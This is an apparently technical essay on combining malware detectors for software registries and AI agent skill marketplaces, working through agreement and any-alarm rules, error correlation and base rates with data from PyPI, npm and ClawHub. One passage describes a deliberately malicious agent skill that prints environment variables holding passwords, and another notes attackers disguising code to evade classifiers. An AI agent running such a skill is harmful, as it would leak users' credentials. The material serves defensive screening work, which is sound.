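# Combining detectors with shared errors to screen software packages and agent skills

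## The arithmetic of combining two detectors

A package registry is a public catalogue where programmers publish reusable code, which other programmers' tools download automatically when a project depends on it. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the JavaScript registry npm holds more than 3.57 million packages and has few barriers to publishing. A package can run its own scripts during installation with all the privileges of the user who installs it, so a harmful package can copy a developer's passwords before the developer has used it.

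AI agents now have registries of the same kind. An agent skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tracked ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, as it grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days. About 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so relying on users to screen skills would be unwise.

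Registries use detectors instead. Here, a detector is anything that marks an item as harmful or not. It may be a set of rules that searches code for suspicious patterns, a classifier trained on past malware, an antivirus engine, or an LLM grader, which is a large language model asked to judge an item. ClawHub runs several. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes its static rules, its feed from VirusTotal (a service that pools about seventy antivirus engines) and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that assesses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do. An LLM grader then reads their results and issues the registry's verdict.

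### Two kinds of error, and an example

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag, and its recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It depends on both rates and also on the base rate, which is the share of all screened items that are harmful.

Each of these rates depends on a reference label, the verdict that the investigator treats as the truth. Its meaning varies widely. Xiong and Zhang asked two annotators to mark any skill with a concern that warranted human review, which is a broader category than malice. In the data of Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automated verdicts classed 0.3% of 67,453 skills as "malicious" and another 37.8% as "suspicious". Counting the suspicious skills as harmful would make the base rate more than a hundred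 times higher.

Suppose a registry receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are harmful, and screens them with two detectors, each with a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. A good package scanner achieves about these rates. GuardDog, an open-source rule-based scanner, has a false positive rate of roughly 2.5% and a miss rate of roughly 10% on the benchmark that Guo and colleagues built. For skills, the assumed rates are optimistic. In tests reported by *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. In *AgentTrap* (2026), four other scanner set-ups flagged a smaller share of benign skills, between 3 and 7 of 50, but caught only 26 to 50 of 91 malicious ones.

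Either detector alone would catch 90 of the 100 harmful uploads and raise 1,998 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless ones, for a precision of 4.3%.

### The rules when errors are independent

With two detectors, the registry has to decide what to do when only one raises an alarm. The agreement rule flags an item only if every detector flags it, while the any-alarm rule flags an item if at least one does. Guo and colleagues call these rules intersection and union, and programmers would call them AND and OR. Medicine uses the same two rules to combine diagnostic tests, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2024) records the name "believe-the-positive rule" for the any-alarm version.

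The threshold rule lies between these and flags an item if at least k of n detectors flag it. Majority vote is one case. With two detectors, the only choices are k = 1, which is the any-alarm rule, and k = 2, which is the agreement rule. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025) had ten language models vote on whether code from the Linux kernel contained a security hole, and raised the threshold from 30% to 80% of the votes. The panel got better at clearing patched code and slightly worse at catching the vulnerable versions. Any registry faces the same trade-off when it changes k.

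The two detectors have false positive rates a1 and a2 and miss rates b1 and b2. The usual arithmetic assumes that their errors are independent within each class. Among harmless items, and separately among harmful ones, knowing whether one detector is wrong about an item doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. Across all uploads, two useful detectors will tend to flag the same items because both respond to harm.

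If the two detectors err independently, the agreement rule flags a harmless item with probability a1·a2, because both detectors must err. It misses a harmful item unless both detectors catch it, so the combined miss rate is 1 − (1 − b1)(1 − b2) = b1 + b2 − b1·b2. The any-alarm rule misses a harmful item only if both detectors miss it, which has probability b1·b2, but it flags a harmless item if either detector errs, which has probability a1 + a2 − a1·a2.

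In the example, the agreement rule has a false positive rate of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or 40 false alarms, and it catches 81 harmful uploads. The any-alarm rule catches 99 but raises about 3,956 false alarms. On these figures, the agreement rule looks like a good trade-off, because it catches 9 fewer harmful uploads than a single detector but removes 98% of the false alarms.

### What the base rate does to precision

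Precision is easiest to follow in odds. The odds that a flagged item is harmful equal the odds that any upload is harmful, multiplied by recall divided by the false positive rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [recall / false positive rate]

In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 999. A single detector multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, which leaves them far short of even. If the detectors' errors are independent, the agreement rule multiplies the starting odds by 0.81 / 0.0004 = 2,025 and brings precision to 67%. The any-alarm rule multiplies them by only 25, and its precision is 2.4%.

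This is why precision figures from benchmarks do not carry over to registries. Guo and colleagues measured 97% precision for GuardDog on a benchmark where 47% of the packages were malicious. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 3.5% in a registry where one upload in a thousand is harmful. The real figure may be higher, because Guo and colleagues drew their benign packages from the most downloaded ones, which they expect to trigger more false alarms than ordinary packages do. But to maintain 97% precision in that registry, GuardDog would have to flag no more than about one harmless package in 36,000.

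### Adding the covariance

Independence is a strong assumption. Two rule sets that both react to installation scripts will both wrongly flag the same legitimate build tool. To allow for such shared errors, let c0 be the covariance of the two detectors' errors among harmless items, which is the probability that both err minus the a1·a2 expected under independence. Let c1 be the same quantity for misses among harmful items. The probability that both detectors flag a harmless item is then a1·a2 + c0. The probability that at least one flags it is a1 + a2 − a1·a2 − c0, because a1 + a2 double-counts the items that both flag.

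| Rule | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | a1·a2 + c0 | b1 + b2 − b1·b2 − c1 |
| Any alarm | a1 + a2 − a1·a2 − c0 | b1·b2 + c1 |

The same terms appear in statistical models of medical tests, such as the one in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026). Setting both covariances to zero gives the independent case.

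A registry adopts the agreement rule to lower false positives and the any-alarm rule to lower misses. In both cases, positive covariance raises the rate the registry wanted to lower. But the agreement rule then produces fewer misses than independence would predict, and the any-alarm rule produces fewer false alarms. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which deals with mammography, likewise finds that correlation has opposite effects on its two ways of combining tests.

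Covariances are hard to compare because their size depends on the error rates. Error correlation puts them on a common scale. It is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, applied to the detectors' errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Among harmless items, c0 equals phi times the square root of a1(1 − a1)·a2(1 − a2), which reduces to phi·a(1 − a) when both error rates equal a.

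A correlation of 0.4 is reasonable to try. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of LLM graders judging whether one sentence follows from another. That task is not malware screening, so the result shows only that correlations of this size occur. In the example, a correlation of 0.4 makes c0 equal to 0.00784 and c1 equal to 0.036.

| Rule | Error correlation | False alarms | Harmful uploads caught | Precision |
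|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 1,998 | 90 | 4.3% |
| Agreement | 0 | 40 | 81 | 67% |
| Agreement | 0.4 | 823 | 85 | 9% |
| Any alarm | 0 | 3,956 | 99 | 2.4% |
| Any alarm | 0.4 | 3,173 | 95 | 2.9% |

The agreement rule worsens most. Its false alarms rise twentyfold, and one in eleven of the uploads it flags is harmful, compared with two in three in the calculation that assumes independence. At a base rate of 0.3%, ClawHub's share of malicious verdicts, the harmful share of flagged uploads would fall from 86% to 24%. The any-alarm rule worsens less in absolute terms, though its misses rise from 1 to between 4 and 5.

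The second detector is still useful when errors are correlated. Under the agreement rule, it removes 1,175 of the first detector's 1,998 false alarms and loses about 5 catches, or roughly 218 false alarms avoided per lost catch. With independent errors, the figures are 1,958 and 9, which give about the same ratio. The any-alarm rule adds about 218 false alarms for each extra catch at either correlation. When both detectors have the same rates and the correlation is the same in both classes, correlation multiplies the changes in false alarms and catches by the same factor, 1 − phi, so their ratio stays the same. If the correlation is higher among harmless items than among harmful ones, the agreement rule avoids fewer false alarms per lost catch, and the any-alarm rule adds fewer false alarms per extra catch.

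Hudak and colleagues reanalysed studies from the 1990s in which ultrasound operators looked for two signs of Down syndrome in a fetus, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. The false positive rates were 7.3% and 5.0%. Under independence, both signs should appear together in 0.4% of unaffected pregnancies, but the estimate that allows for dependence is 2.6%, which corresponds to a correlation (phi) of about 0.39. Among affected pregnancies the correlation is higher, about 0.73, and treating either sign as a positive result finds 41% of cases, where the independent model predicts 58%. A clinic could not have predicted this from the accuracy of each sign alone. The three statistical models that Hudak and colleagues compared agreed closely on those individual accuracies and differed only on the combinations.

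### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Even a registry that knows nothing about how its detectors' errors coincide can put limits on the result. Both detectors cannot err more often than the better of the two does, and at least one must err as often as the worse of the two. So:

- the agreement rule's false positive rate lies between zero (or a1 + a2 − 1, if that is positive) and the smaller of a1 and a2;
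- the any-alarm rule's false positive rate lies between the larger of a1 and a2 and their sum (or 1, if the sum exceeds it).

The same limits apply to misses, with the rules swapped. The any-alarm rule misses no more than the better detector, and the agreement rule misses at least as much as the worse one.

In the example, the agreement rule must catch between 80 and 90 harmful uploads and raise between 0 and 1,998 false alarms. The any-alarm rule must catch between 90 and 100 and raise between 1,998 and 3,996 false alarms. The ranges for catches are fairly narrow under both rules. The agreement rule's range for false alarms is too wide to be much use, and the number of false alarms under this rule is what a registry most wants to know before it starts blocking packages automatically.

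Independence is very close to one end of that range. Errors can also be negatively correlated. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) describes how this could plausibly happen when two tests each pick up a different subgroup of the people who have the condition. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of malware could behave like this. But when errors are rare, the negative correlation can only be weak. The lowest possible phi between two detectors with 2% false positives is about −0.02, which would reduce the false alarms under agreement from 40 to 0. Positive correlation can raise them to 1,998, so a registry that assumes independence is assuming something near the best case.

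Unequal rates narrow the range of phi as well. If one detector flags 2% of harmless items and another flags 20%, the first cannot share most of the second's false positives, so phi cannot exceed 0.29 even if the second detector repeats every false positive of the first. For this reason, Hudak and colleagues build their model on odds ratios, which have no such ceiling. The choice of scale matters because the same phi of 0.4 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 58 for the example's false positives but only about 13 for its misses.

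### Why rare errors suffer most

For two detectors with the same false positive rate a, the agreement rule's rate is a² + phi·a(1 − a). Dividing by a², the value under independence, gives the factor by which correlation inflates it:

1 + phi·(1 − a)/a

A given correlation increases the factor more when errors are rarer. With phi = 0.4, the factor is about 400 at a false positive rate a of 0.1%, 20.6 at 2%, and 1.3 at 55%, the rate of Cisco's skill scanner, where the correlation makes little difference. For the miss rate under the any-alarm rule, b replaces a, and the factor is 4.6 with b = 0.10.

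Suppose the second detector copies the first one's answer with some probability and otherwise decides independently at the same error rate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the copying probability then equals Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic that is the same as phi when the error rates are equal. So a correlation of 0.4 is as if the second detector copied 40% of its answers. When the first detector wrongly flags a package, the second copies the error in 40% of cases and errs independently in 2% of the rest, for a total of 41%. If the detectors were fully independent, the total would be 2%. Improving both detectors moves the 2% towards zero but doesn't change the 40%.

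So when two detectors have equal error rates, the second can remove at most a share 1 − phi of the first one's false alarms. If phi is 0.4, that limit is 60%, however accurate the detectors become. An engineer who squares a small false positive rate to argue for automatic blocking can therefore underestimate the combined rate by orders of magnitude.

Rare joint errors are also hard to measure. A test set of 60 harmless skills would yield, on average, 0.5 joint false positives at a correlation of 0.4 and almost none under independence, so an investigator who finds none learns very little about the correlation. The 7,288 benign packages of Guo and colleagues would yield about 60 at that correlation and about 3 under independence, enough to tell the two apart.

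### More than two detectors

If the detectors' errors are independent and their error rates are equal, the calculation for a threshold rule is a binomial sum. If the registry in the example adds a third detector of the same quality and flags whatever at least two of the three flag, it gets 118 false alarms and 97 catches, which seems to combine few false alarms with many catches.

When errors are correlated, the pairwise figures no longer determine how many false alarms the majority rule raises. If each pair of detectors has an error correlation of 0.4 among harmless items, the rule could raise anywhere from 823 to about 2,470 false alarms, depending on how often all three detectors err together. The upper figure, which is worse than a single detector's, occurs when joint errors always involve exactly two detectors and the pair varies. This seems unlikely in practice, but pairwise correlations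 alone are not enough to rule it out. Hudak and colleagues name the growing number of dependencies as the main obstacle to extending their model beyond two tests.

Larger panels can be summarized more roughly by their number of effective votes, which is how many independent detectors would carry as much information as the correlated panel. Kohli computes it as n / (1 + (n − 1)·phi), where phi is now the average over all pairs. Two detectors with a correlation of 0.4 amount to about 1.4 effective votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it describes how precise an average is, and it does not give the false positive rate of any particular rule. The registry needs the detectors' joint errors to calculate that rate.

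### Why overlap and kappa do not measure error correlation

Registries rarely know their detectors' joint errors, but they can always count how often the detectors agree. Two common measures of agreement are Jaccard overlap and Cohen's kappa. Jaccard overlap is the number of items that both detectors flag, divided by the number that at least one flags. Cohen's kappa takes the share of items on which the two verdicts match, subtracts the share expected by chance given how often each detector flags, and divides the result by one minus that expected share. Two detectors can have a low value on either measure and still make many of the same mistakes.

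Neither statistic supports that reading, because both lump correct joint flags together with mistaken ones. The example's detectors show how badly this can go. Keep their error rates fixed and change only the error correlation and the share of harmful items:

| Share of items that are harmful | Error correlation | Jaccard overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
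| 50% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On a balanced benchmark, two detectors with independent errors reach a kappa of 0.78 because both are usually right. In the registry, the same pair has a kappa of 0.04. This difference comes from the test sets, so one pair's benchmark kappa and another pair's registry kappa can't be used to compare their errors.

The measured overlap between two detectors also depends on how often each one flags. In the ClawHub data of Koc and colleagues, SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of skills and the static rules flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged (3,511 of 4,434), while the static rules flagged only 11% of those that SkillSpector flagged. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.104 and their kappa is 0.082. Because the static rules flag so few skills, these values could not have exceeded 0.135 and 0.138, even if SkillSpector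 had flagged every skill that the static rules did. *Context Matters* (2026) reports the same asymmetry among five scanners on another skill marketplace, where the chance that scanner B confirms a flag from scanner A is often quite different from the reverse. Xiong and Zhang rightly warn that weak overlap is not evidence that scanners complement each other.

One remedy is to compute kappa on errors, by marking each verdict right or wrong against the reference label and checking whether the two detectors are wrong on the same items. Researchers who compare vision models with people call this error consistency. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that it is exactly a rescaled covariance, and that raw overlap in correctness, without the correction for chance, mostly reflects how accurate the two parties are. But *Beyond accuracy* (2020) acknowledges that kappa still depends on accuracy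 even after correcting for it, and Klein and colleagues show that kappa must stay low whenever the two accuracies differ widely. Kohli argues that kappa mixes up prevalence with dependence and therefore prefers phi, although phi has a milder form of the same problem, as the 0.29 ceiling above shows.

The formulas for the two rules also need separate error correlations for harmless and harmful items, because pooling the classes can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two detectors each flag 30% of harmless items and miss 2% of harmful ones, with independent errors within each class. If their errors are pooled over a test set that is half harmful, phi is 0.15. When one detector errs, the item is more likely to be harmless, so the other detector is more likely to have erred too.

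Wrong reference labels can also create correlation. When a label is wrong and both detectors are right, both are counted as having erred. Suppose the example's two detectors err independently, but 1% of a supposedly harmless test set is in fact harmful. Both detectors will usually flag the mislabelled items, and the measured error correlation among "harmless" items will be 0.27. Contamination on that scale is plausible. Three experts reviewed 7,787 packages from existing malware collections for Guo and colleagues and removed 1,367 as not recognisably malicious. Those labels erred in the opposite direction, which inflates the apparent correlation of misses. Two detectors that both correctly pass a harmless package appear to have missed the same malware.

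## The case for requiring agreement

The case for the agreement rule rests on how little time people have to deal with alarms. At a public registry, these people are often volunteers.

### What PyPI's administrators wanted

For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two maintainers of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and an academic who studies malicious code. PyPI had introduced its own malware checks in 2020 and disabled them two years later. The maintainers said the checks raised so many false alarms that they were almost worthless. An administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases, and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. At a minute per alert, reviewing the malicious packages alone would take the full 20 minutes.

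This helps to explain why the administrators considered even a 0.01% false positive rate too high, although it would mean only about two false alarms a week. Vu and colleagues put the ideal rate at no more than 0.001% for a check that runs after publication, and lower still for one that blocks publication, where a false alarm holds up a legitimate release and the publisher needs a way to appeal. The administrators worried much less about missed malware. They noted that many malicious packages have almost no downloads, and they believed that a skilled attacker could get past any automated check. They mainly wanted a detector to clear away frequent, low-effort attacks. These views come from only three interviews, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware.

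In 2022, none of the tools that Vu and colleagues tested came close to this standard. Their benchmark had 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. They ran PyPI's own checks, Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor and a rule set called Bandit4Mal, first on installation scripts and then on all Python files. False positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%. On all files, PyPI's checks flagged a larger share of the popular packages (94%) than of the malicious ones (86%).

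Requiring more alerts from the same tool didn't help much. PyPI's checks never raised more than three alerts on a malicious package's installation script, but raised 45 on one benign package's script. A longer script has more code that can trigger alerts, so a high alert count is a poor substitute for a second detector.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, tested a system of LLM agents on 500 malicious and 2,500 benign PyPI packages. The system caught 98.4% of the malicious packages and flagged two benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.08%. That is still eight times the rate the administrators rejected. The test was also too small to establish a rate as low as they wanted, which would take about 30,000 benign packages without a false alarm.

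PyPI has moved towards requiring agreement, though among human reporters rather than detectors. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a reversible status that stops users from installing a suspect project until an administrator lifts it. At the time, PyPI had one full-time security employee. To cover nights and weekends, it proposed automatic quarantine after two reports from vetted researchers, or one from a vetted researcher and one from any other user. This is a threshold rule with k = 2. An automatic system was running by spring 2026, when reports from trusted reporters triggered the quarantine of the compromised package telnyx, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

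### What a low false positive rate costs

A registry can also reduce false alarms by making a single detector stricter. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that scores each Python package, then varied the score at which it raises an alarm. They ran it on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in 2025, of which 216 turned out to be malicious.

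| Target false positive rate | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 743 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 247 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 2.2 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 0.9 |

As the screening gets stricter, it loses more catches for each false alarm it removes. Going from 10% to 1% removed 8,371 false alarms and lost 16 catches, or about 520 false alarms for each lost catch. Going from 1% to 0.1% removed 700 false alarms and lost 88 catches, or about 8 for each. The true losses may be larger, because the labels came from public lists of malware and manual checks of what the detectors flagged, so a malicious release that nobody noticed does not count as a miss.

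Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI. They calculate that reviewing its false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, which is within the 20 minutes administrators have. But reviewers can't know in advance which alarms are false, so they would have to review the correct ones too, which brings the total to about 33 minutes.

The 10% setting would raise far too many alarms for PyPI's volunteers to handle, but it was easily manageable for a large software company that watched only the 584 Python packages its products depended on. These had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, and the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.2 a day. No attack hit any of the packages during the trial, so the trial measured the workload but not the recall. A company in this position has little need for a second detector to cut its alarms.

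### Cascades

For PyPI, a second detector might be better than a stricter setting. The registry could keep the 1% setting and pass its 961 alarms to the second detector. To beat the 0.1% setting, the second detector would have to clear at least 700 of the 781 false alarms and confirm more than 92 of the 180 correct ones.

In a cascade, the detector that is cheaper to run screens every item, and a second detector checks only the items that the first one flagged. The cascade flags an item only if both detectors do, so it has the same error rates as the agreement rule, including the effect of any error correlation, as long as the second detector would give the same verdicts if it ran on everything. The cascade saves money by not running the second detector on items that the first one clears, since the agreement rule would pass those items regardless of the second detector's verdict.

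If the detectors cost c1 and c2 per item and the cheaper one runs first, flagging a share s of all items for the second to check, the average cost per item falls from c1 + c2 to c1 + s·c2. In the earlier example of 100,000 uploads, the first detector flags 2,088, so the second runs on only 2.1% of them. But the first detector also clears 10 of the 100 harmful uploads, and no later stage can catch them. It therefore makes sense to tune the first detector to flag more readily and use the second to remove the false alarms.

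*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog, describes a cascade in use there, so it is a company's account of its own product. An inexpensive LLM grader marks each proposed code change as suspicious or benign. Suspicious changes go to an agent built on a stronger model, which can inspect files, look into the author's account history and check the packages that the change would bring in.

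On 690 test changes, the two-stage design reduced false positives from 17 to 0 and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. The one remaining error must be a false negative. Zero false positives in a sample of this size is still compatible with a true rate of 0.4%, forty times the rate that PyPI's administrators called too high. The system detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages. Doutre and colleagues describe its false positive rate on benign packages as low but do not give a figure.

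They estimate that screening costs an average of $0.025 for a package of median size and $0.072 for one at the 90th percentile, assuming that the grader clears 95% of packages. On their figures, running the agent on every package would raise these averages to about $0.19 and $0.72.

Datadog's engineers also encountered early misses. The inexpensive grader had no lookup tools, and it accepted web domains that imitated Datadog's own. The engineers made the grader stricter and added an automatic check against a list of imitation domains.

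Unlike the plain agreement rule, their cascade gives the agent the grader's verdict, along with an outline of the code, when it examines a package. If seeing the verdict makes the agent more likely to agree with it, the two will share more errors than one would expect from testing each separately.

### Raising the number of votes

A registry with a larger panel can use a threshold rule and adjust how many votes it requires. DVDR-LLM is Zibaeirad and Vieira's ten-model panel for Linux code. They suggest a high threshold for critical systems that need almost no false positives and a low one where recall matters more.

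At a threshold of 60%, the panel's reported precision and recall were both higher than its average member's. For flaws within a single function, precision was 61% against the members' average of 48%, and recall was 58% against 53%. For flaws spread over several files, precision was 57% against 50%, and recall was 82% against 64%.

At 70%, where one more model has to agree, the panel caught 107 vulnerable samples when the prompt named the known flaw, while the average model caught 178. The panel correctly cleared 185 patched samples, against an average of 123. It therefore avoided 62 false alarms but lost 71 catches. Without the hint, it avoided 34 false alarms and lost 25 catches. Every vulnerable sample in the test has a patched counterpart, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The panel flagged less often but was hardly better at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

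Requiring one more vote thus lowered recall from above the average model's to well below it. This drop is sharper than the slight decline in accuracy that Zibaeirad and Vieira describe as the threshold rises, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The individual models' average precision was also close to 50% on a balanced test, about what guessing would achieve, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

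### Lost recall, and the reply

The main objection to requiring agreement is that it discards correct alarms. For one flaw in the Linux test, in code that reads file sizes, only two of the ten models recognised the vulnerable version without a hint, so any threshold above two votes would have missed it.

Attackers can exploit the agreement rule because they need to fool only one detector. Montaruli and colleagues disguised malicious packages by rewriting their code without changing what it did. At a 1% false positive rate, their classifier's recall fell from 95% to 24%, and no agreement rule that included it could have caught more than that. Retraining on disguised examples raised recall to 87%.

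Waiting for confirmation also leaves users exposed for longer. The first report on telnyx reached PyPI 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and the automatic quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later. Acting on the first report would have cut users' exposure by more than half.

Those who favour requiring agreement can reply that an alarm is useless if nobody reviews it, and the SAP figures support this. Suppose a volunteer has 20 minutes a week, enough to review about 106 alarms over the 37 days, and takes them in random order. The volunteer would find about 2 malicious releases at the 10% setting, 56 at 0.1% and 73 at 0.05%, even though the detector catches far fewer at that last setting.

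This reply is weaker when a detector provides scores, because the volunteer could start with the highest scores and do about as well at any setting. It also does not apply to the software company, whose engineers could review every alarm.

### When agreement pays

Requiring agreement is worthwhile only if false alarms do enough harm compared with misses. In the earlier example, the agreement rule avoids about 218 false alarms for each catch it loses, so it is worth using if a miss does less than about 218 times as much harm as a false alarm. Reviewing 218 alarms at a minute each would take about three and a half hours. To save that time, many people would accept missing a malicious package that hardly anyone installs. But it would be a bad trade for the Python package LiteLLM, because users downloaded its compromised versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI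 quarantined it.

False alarms do much more harm when other software acts on them without review. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes how a security advisory wrongly marked the npm package stylus as malware in July 2025, because an account associated with stylus had published a different, malicious package. The mistake disrupted projects that relied on stylus.

In May 2026, the automated scanner Amazon Inspector reported a release of FastAPI, a widely used web framework, as malicious because it listed an undocumented dependency with a similar name. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, included the report as *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) until withdrawing it on 26 May. According to Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives Hit npm*, it was one of 157 false reports withdrawn that day, which had come from Inspector and entered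 the database without validation. Requiring a second detector to agree might have stopped many of them, provided that detector did not react to the same features.

Each detector must also miss little on its own, because a rule that requires both to agree misses everything that either one misses. GuardDog did well on the npm benchmark of Guo and colleagues, but Montaruli and colleagues found that it caught only 6.6% of the malicious packages in a Python dataset at a 1% false positive rate. Their own classifier caught 95%. Requiring both to agree at those settings would reduce recall to at most 6.6%.

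Finally, the detectors must rarely flag the same harmless packages. To clear 700 of the 781 false alarms on PyPI, a second detector with the same false positive rate as the first would need an error correlation below about 0.1 among harmless packages. At a correlation of 0.4, about 316 false alarms would remain. With a miss rate of 10%, the second detector would still confirm at least 158 of the 180 catches, compared with 92 at the stricter setting. But reviewers would face about 90 alarms a week, more than four times as many as PyPI's administrators said they had time for.

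## The case for acting on any alarm

The argument for the any-alarm rule is that detectors examine different things, so one alarm may be the only warning a registry gets. For example, the security firm Trail of Bits published a deliberately malicious skill called csv-summarizer. Its stated purpose is to summarize a spreadsheet, but it also prints every environment variable, and these often contain passwords. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the guide to the program behind ClawHub's checks, includes a sample scan of the skill. Cisco's scanner rated it safe, while SkillSpector reported two problems and recommended caution. With these two scanners, the agreement rule would have let the skill through.

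The any-alarm rule is more useful when each detector misses a lot and the others catch much of what it misses. In the earlier example, each detector already catches 90% of harmful uploads, so each catches few that the other misses, and the rule adds about 218 false alarms for each extra catch.

### Ten antivirus engines

Antivirus engines were in that position in 2007. In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian ran ten of them on 7,220 malware samples from a single year, gathered by a security company using decoy computers, spam traps and automated web browsing. Every engine had signatures current as of the day after collection ended. The average engine detected about 82% of the samples, while 98% were detected by at least one of the ten.

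The gap was wider for recent malware. These are the average detection rates over all combinations of a given number of engines, when one alarm is enough:

| Malware collected in the | 1 engine | 2 engines | 3 engines | 5 engines | 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 59.6% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Last month | 63.1% | 81.0% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Last three months | 73.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 96.7% |

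The choice of engines mattered as much as their number. On the last week's malware, the best three engines together detected 93.6%, almost as much as all ten. The worst three detected 69.1%, less than the best single engine (78.6%). A weak engine could still be useful beside another weak one. ClamAV had the lowest detection rate on the three-month samples, but adding it raised Symantec's coverage by 17.8%, compared with only 1.5% for Kaspersky's.

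The engines tended to miss the same samples. If their misses had been independent, both engines in an average pair would have missed 6.7% of the three-month samples. They missed 12.3%, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3. With independent misses, all ten engines would have missed fewer than one sample in a million, but they missed about one in 30. The any-alarm rule therefore helped much less than it would have if the misses were independent, though it still lowered the miss rate from 26% for the average engine to 3%.

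The same figures can be used to estimate how often only one engine detected a sample. Dropping one of the ten engines at random lowers detection of the last week's malware from 94.4% to 94.0%. A sample that only one engine detects has a one in ten chance of losing that engine, so about 4% of that week's samples had a single alarm, or between 3% and 5% allowing for rounding. Over the whole year's samples, the share was 1.4%. The weekly figure probably rests on few samples, since collection averaged 20 a day. But vendors have had less time to catch up with new malware, so single alarms should be more common at the stage when registries screen uploads.

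Waiting for a second engine could take a long time. Oberheide and colleagues used archived signature files to date McAfee's detections. McAfee's updates eventually covered 5,147 samples, which it detected an average of 48 days after they were collected.

### How many engines should agree

To study false alarms, Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools. They then raised the number of engines that had to flag a file before it counted as malicious.

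| | One engine required | Two required | Three required | Four required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 97.7% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| False alarms left | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Requiring a second engine to agree removed seven of the 12 false alarms but missed about 100 more of the 7,220 malware samples. Even when four engines had to agree, the panel detected more malware than the average engine did alone. Two weaknesses in the test limit how far these results support a low threshold over the any-alarm rule. The harmless files were included because an engine had flagged them, so the test gives no false positive rate. The detection rates cover a year's malware, most of which the vendors had had months to analyse. On the last week's samples, requiring a second engine would have lowered detection by about 4 percentage points instead of 1.4.

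VirusTotal's panel is much larger, so the any-alarm rule would produce more false alarms. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* gives an example in which two of 64 vendors flag a skill as malicious, one calls it suspicious and 61 call it clean. If each of 64 engines wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless files and their errors were independent, 6.2% of harmless files would trigger at least one alarm, but only 0.2% would trigger two or more.

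That second figure is too optimistic if engines copy one another's labels. VirusTotal returns each engine's result, so a vendor could copy a competitor's detection without analysing the file. Suppose the 64 engines formed 32 pairs, and the engines in each pair always gave the same label. A threshold of two would then wrongly flag 3.2% of harmless files, about 16 times as many as under independence.

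Copying between vendors is a particular problem for thresholds, because a copied label counts as confirmation. Under the any-alarm rule, it changes nothing, since the first engine's alarm has already flagged the file. The number of engines that flag a file does not show whether any of them copied the label. In the tests by Oberheide and colleagues, the average engine detected 52% of day-old malware and 82% of malware from the full year. Vendors may have analysed the older samples themselves or copied each other's labels.

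### Three scanners on ClawHub

Antivirus engines all look for malware in files, but detectors for agent skills have more reason to differ, because the harm may be in a script or in the plain-language instructions that an agent follows. Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public skills in a snapshot from 31 May 2026.

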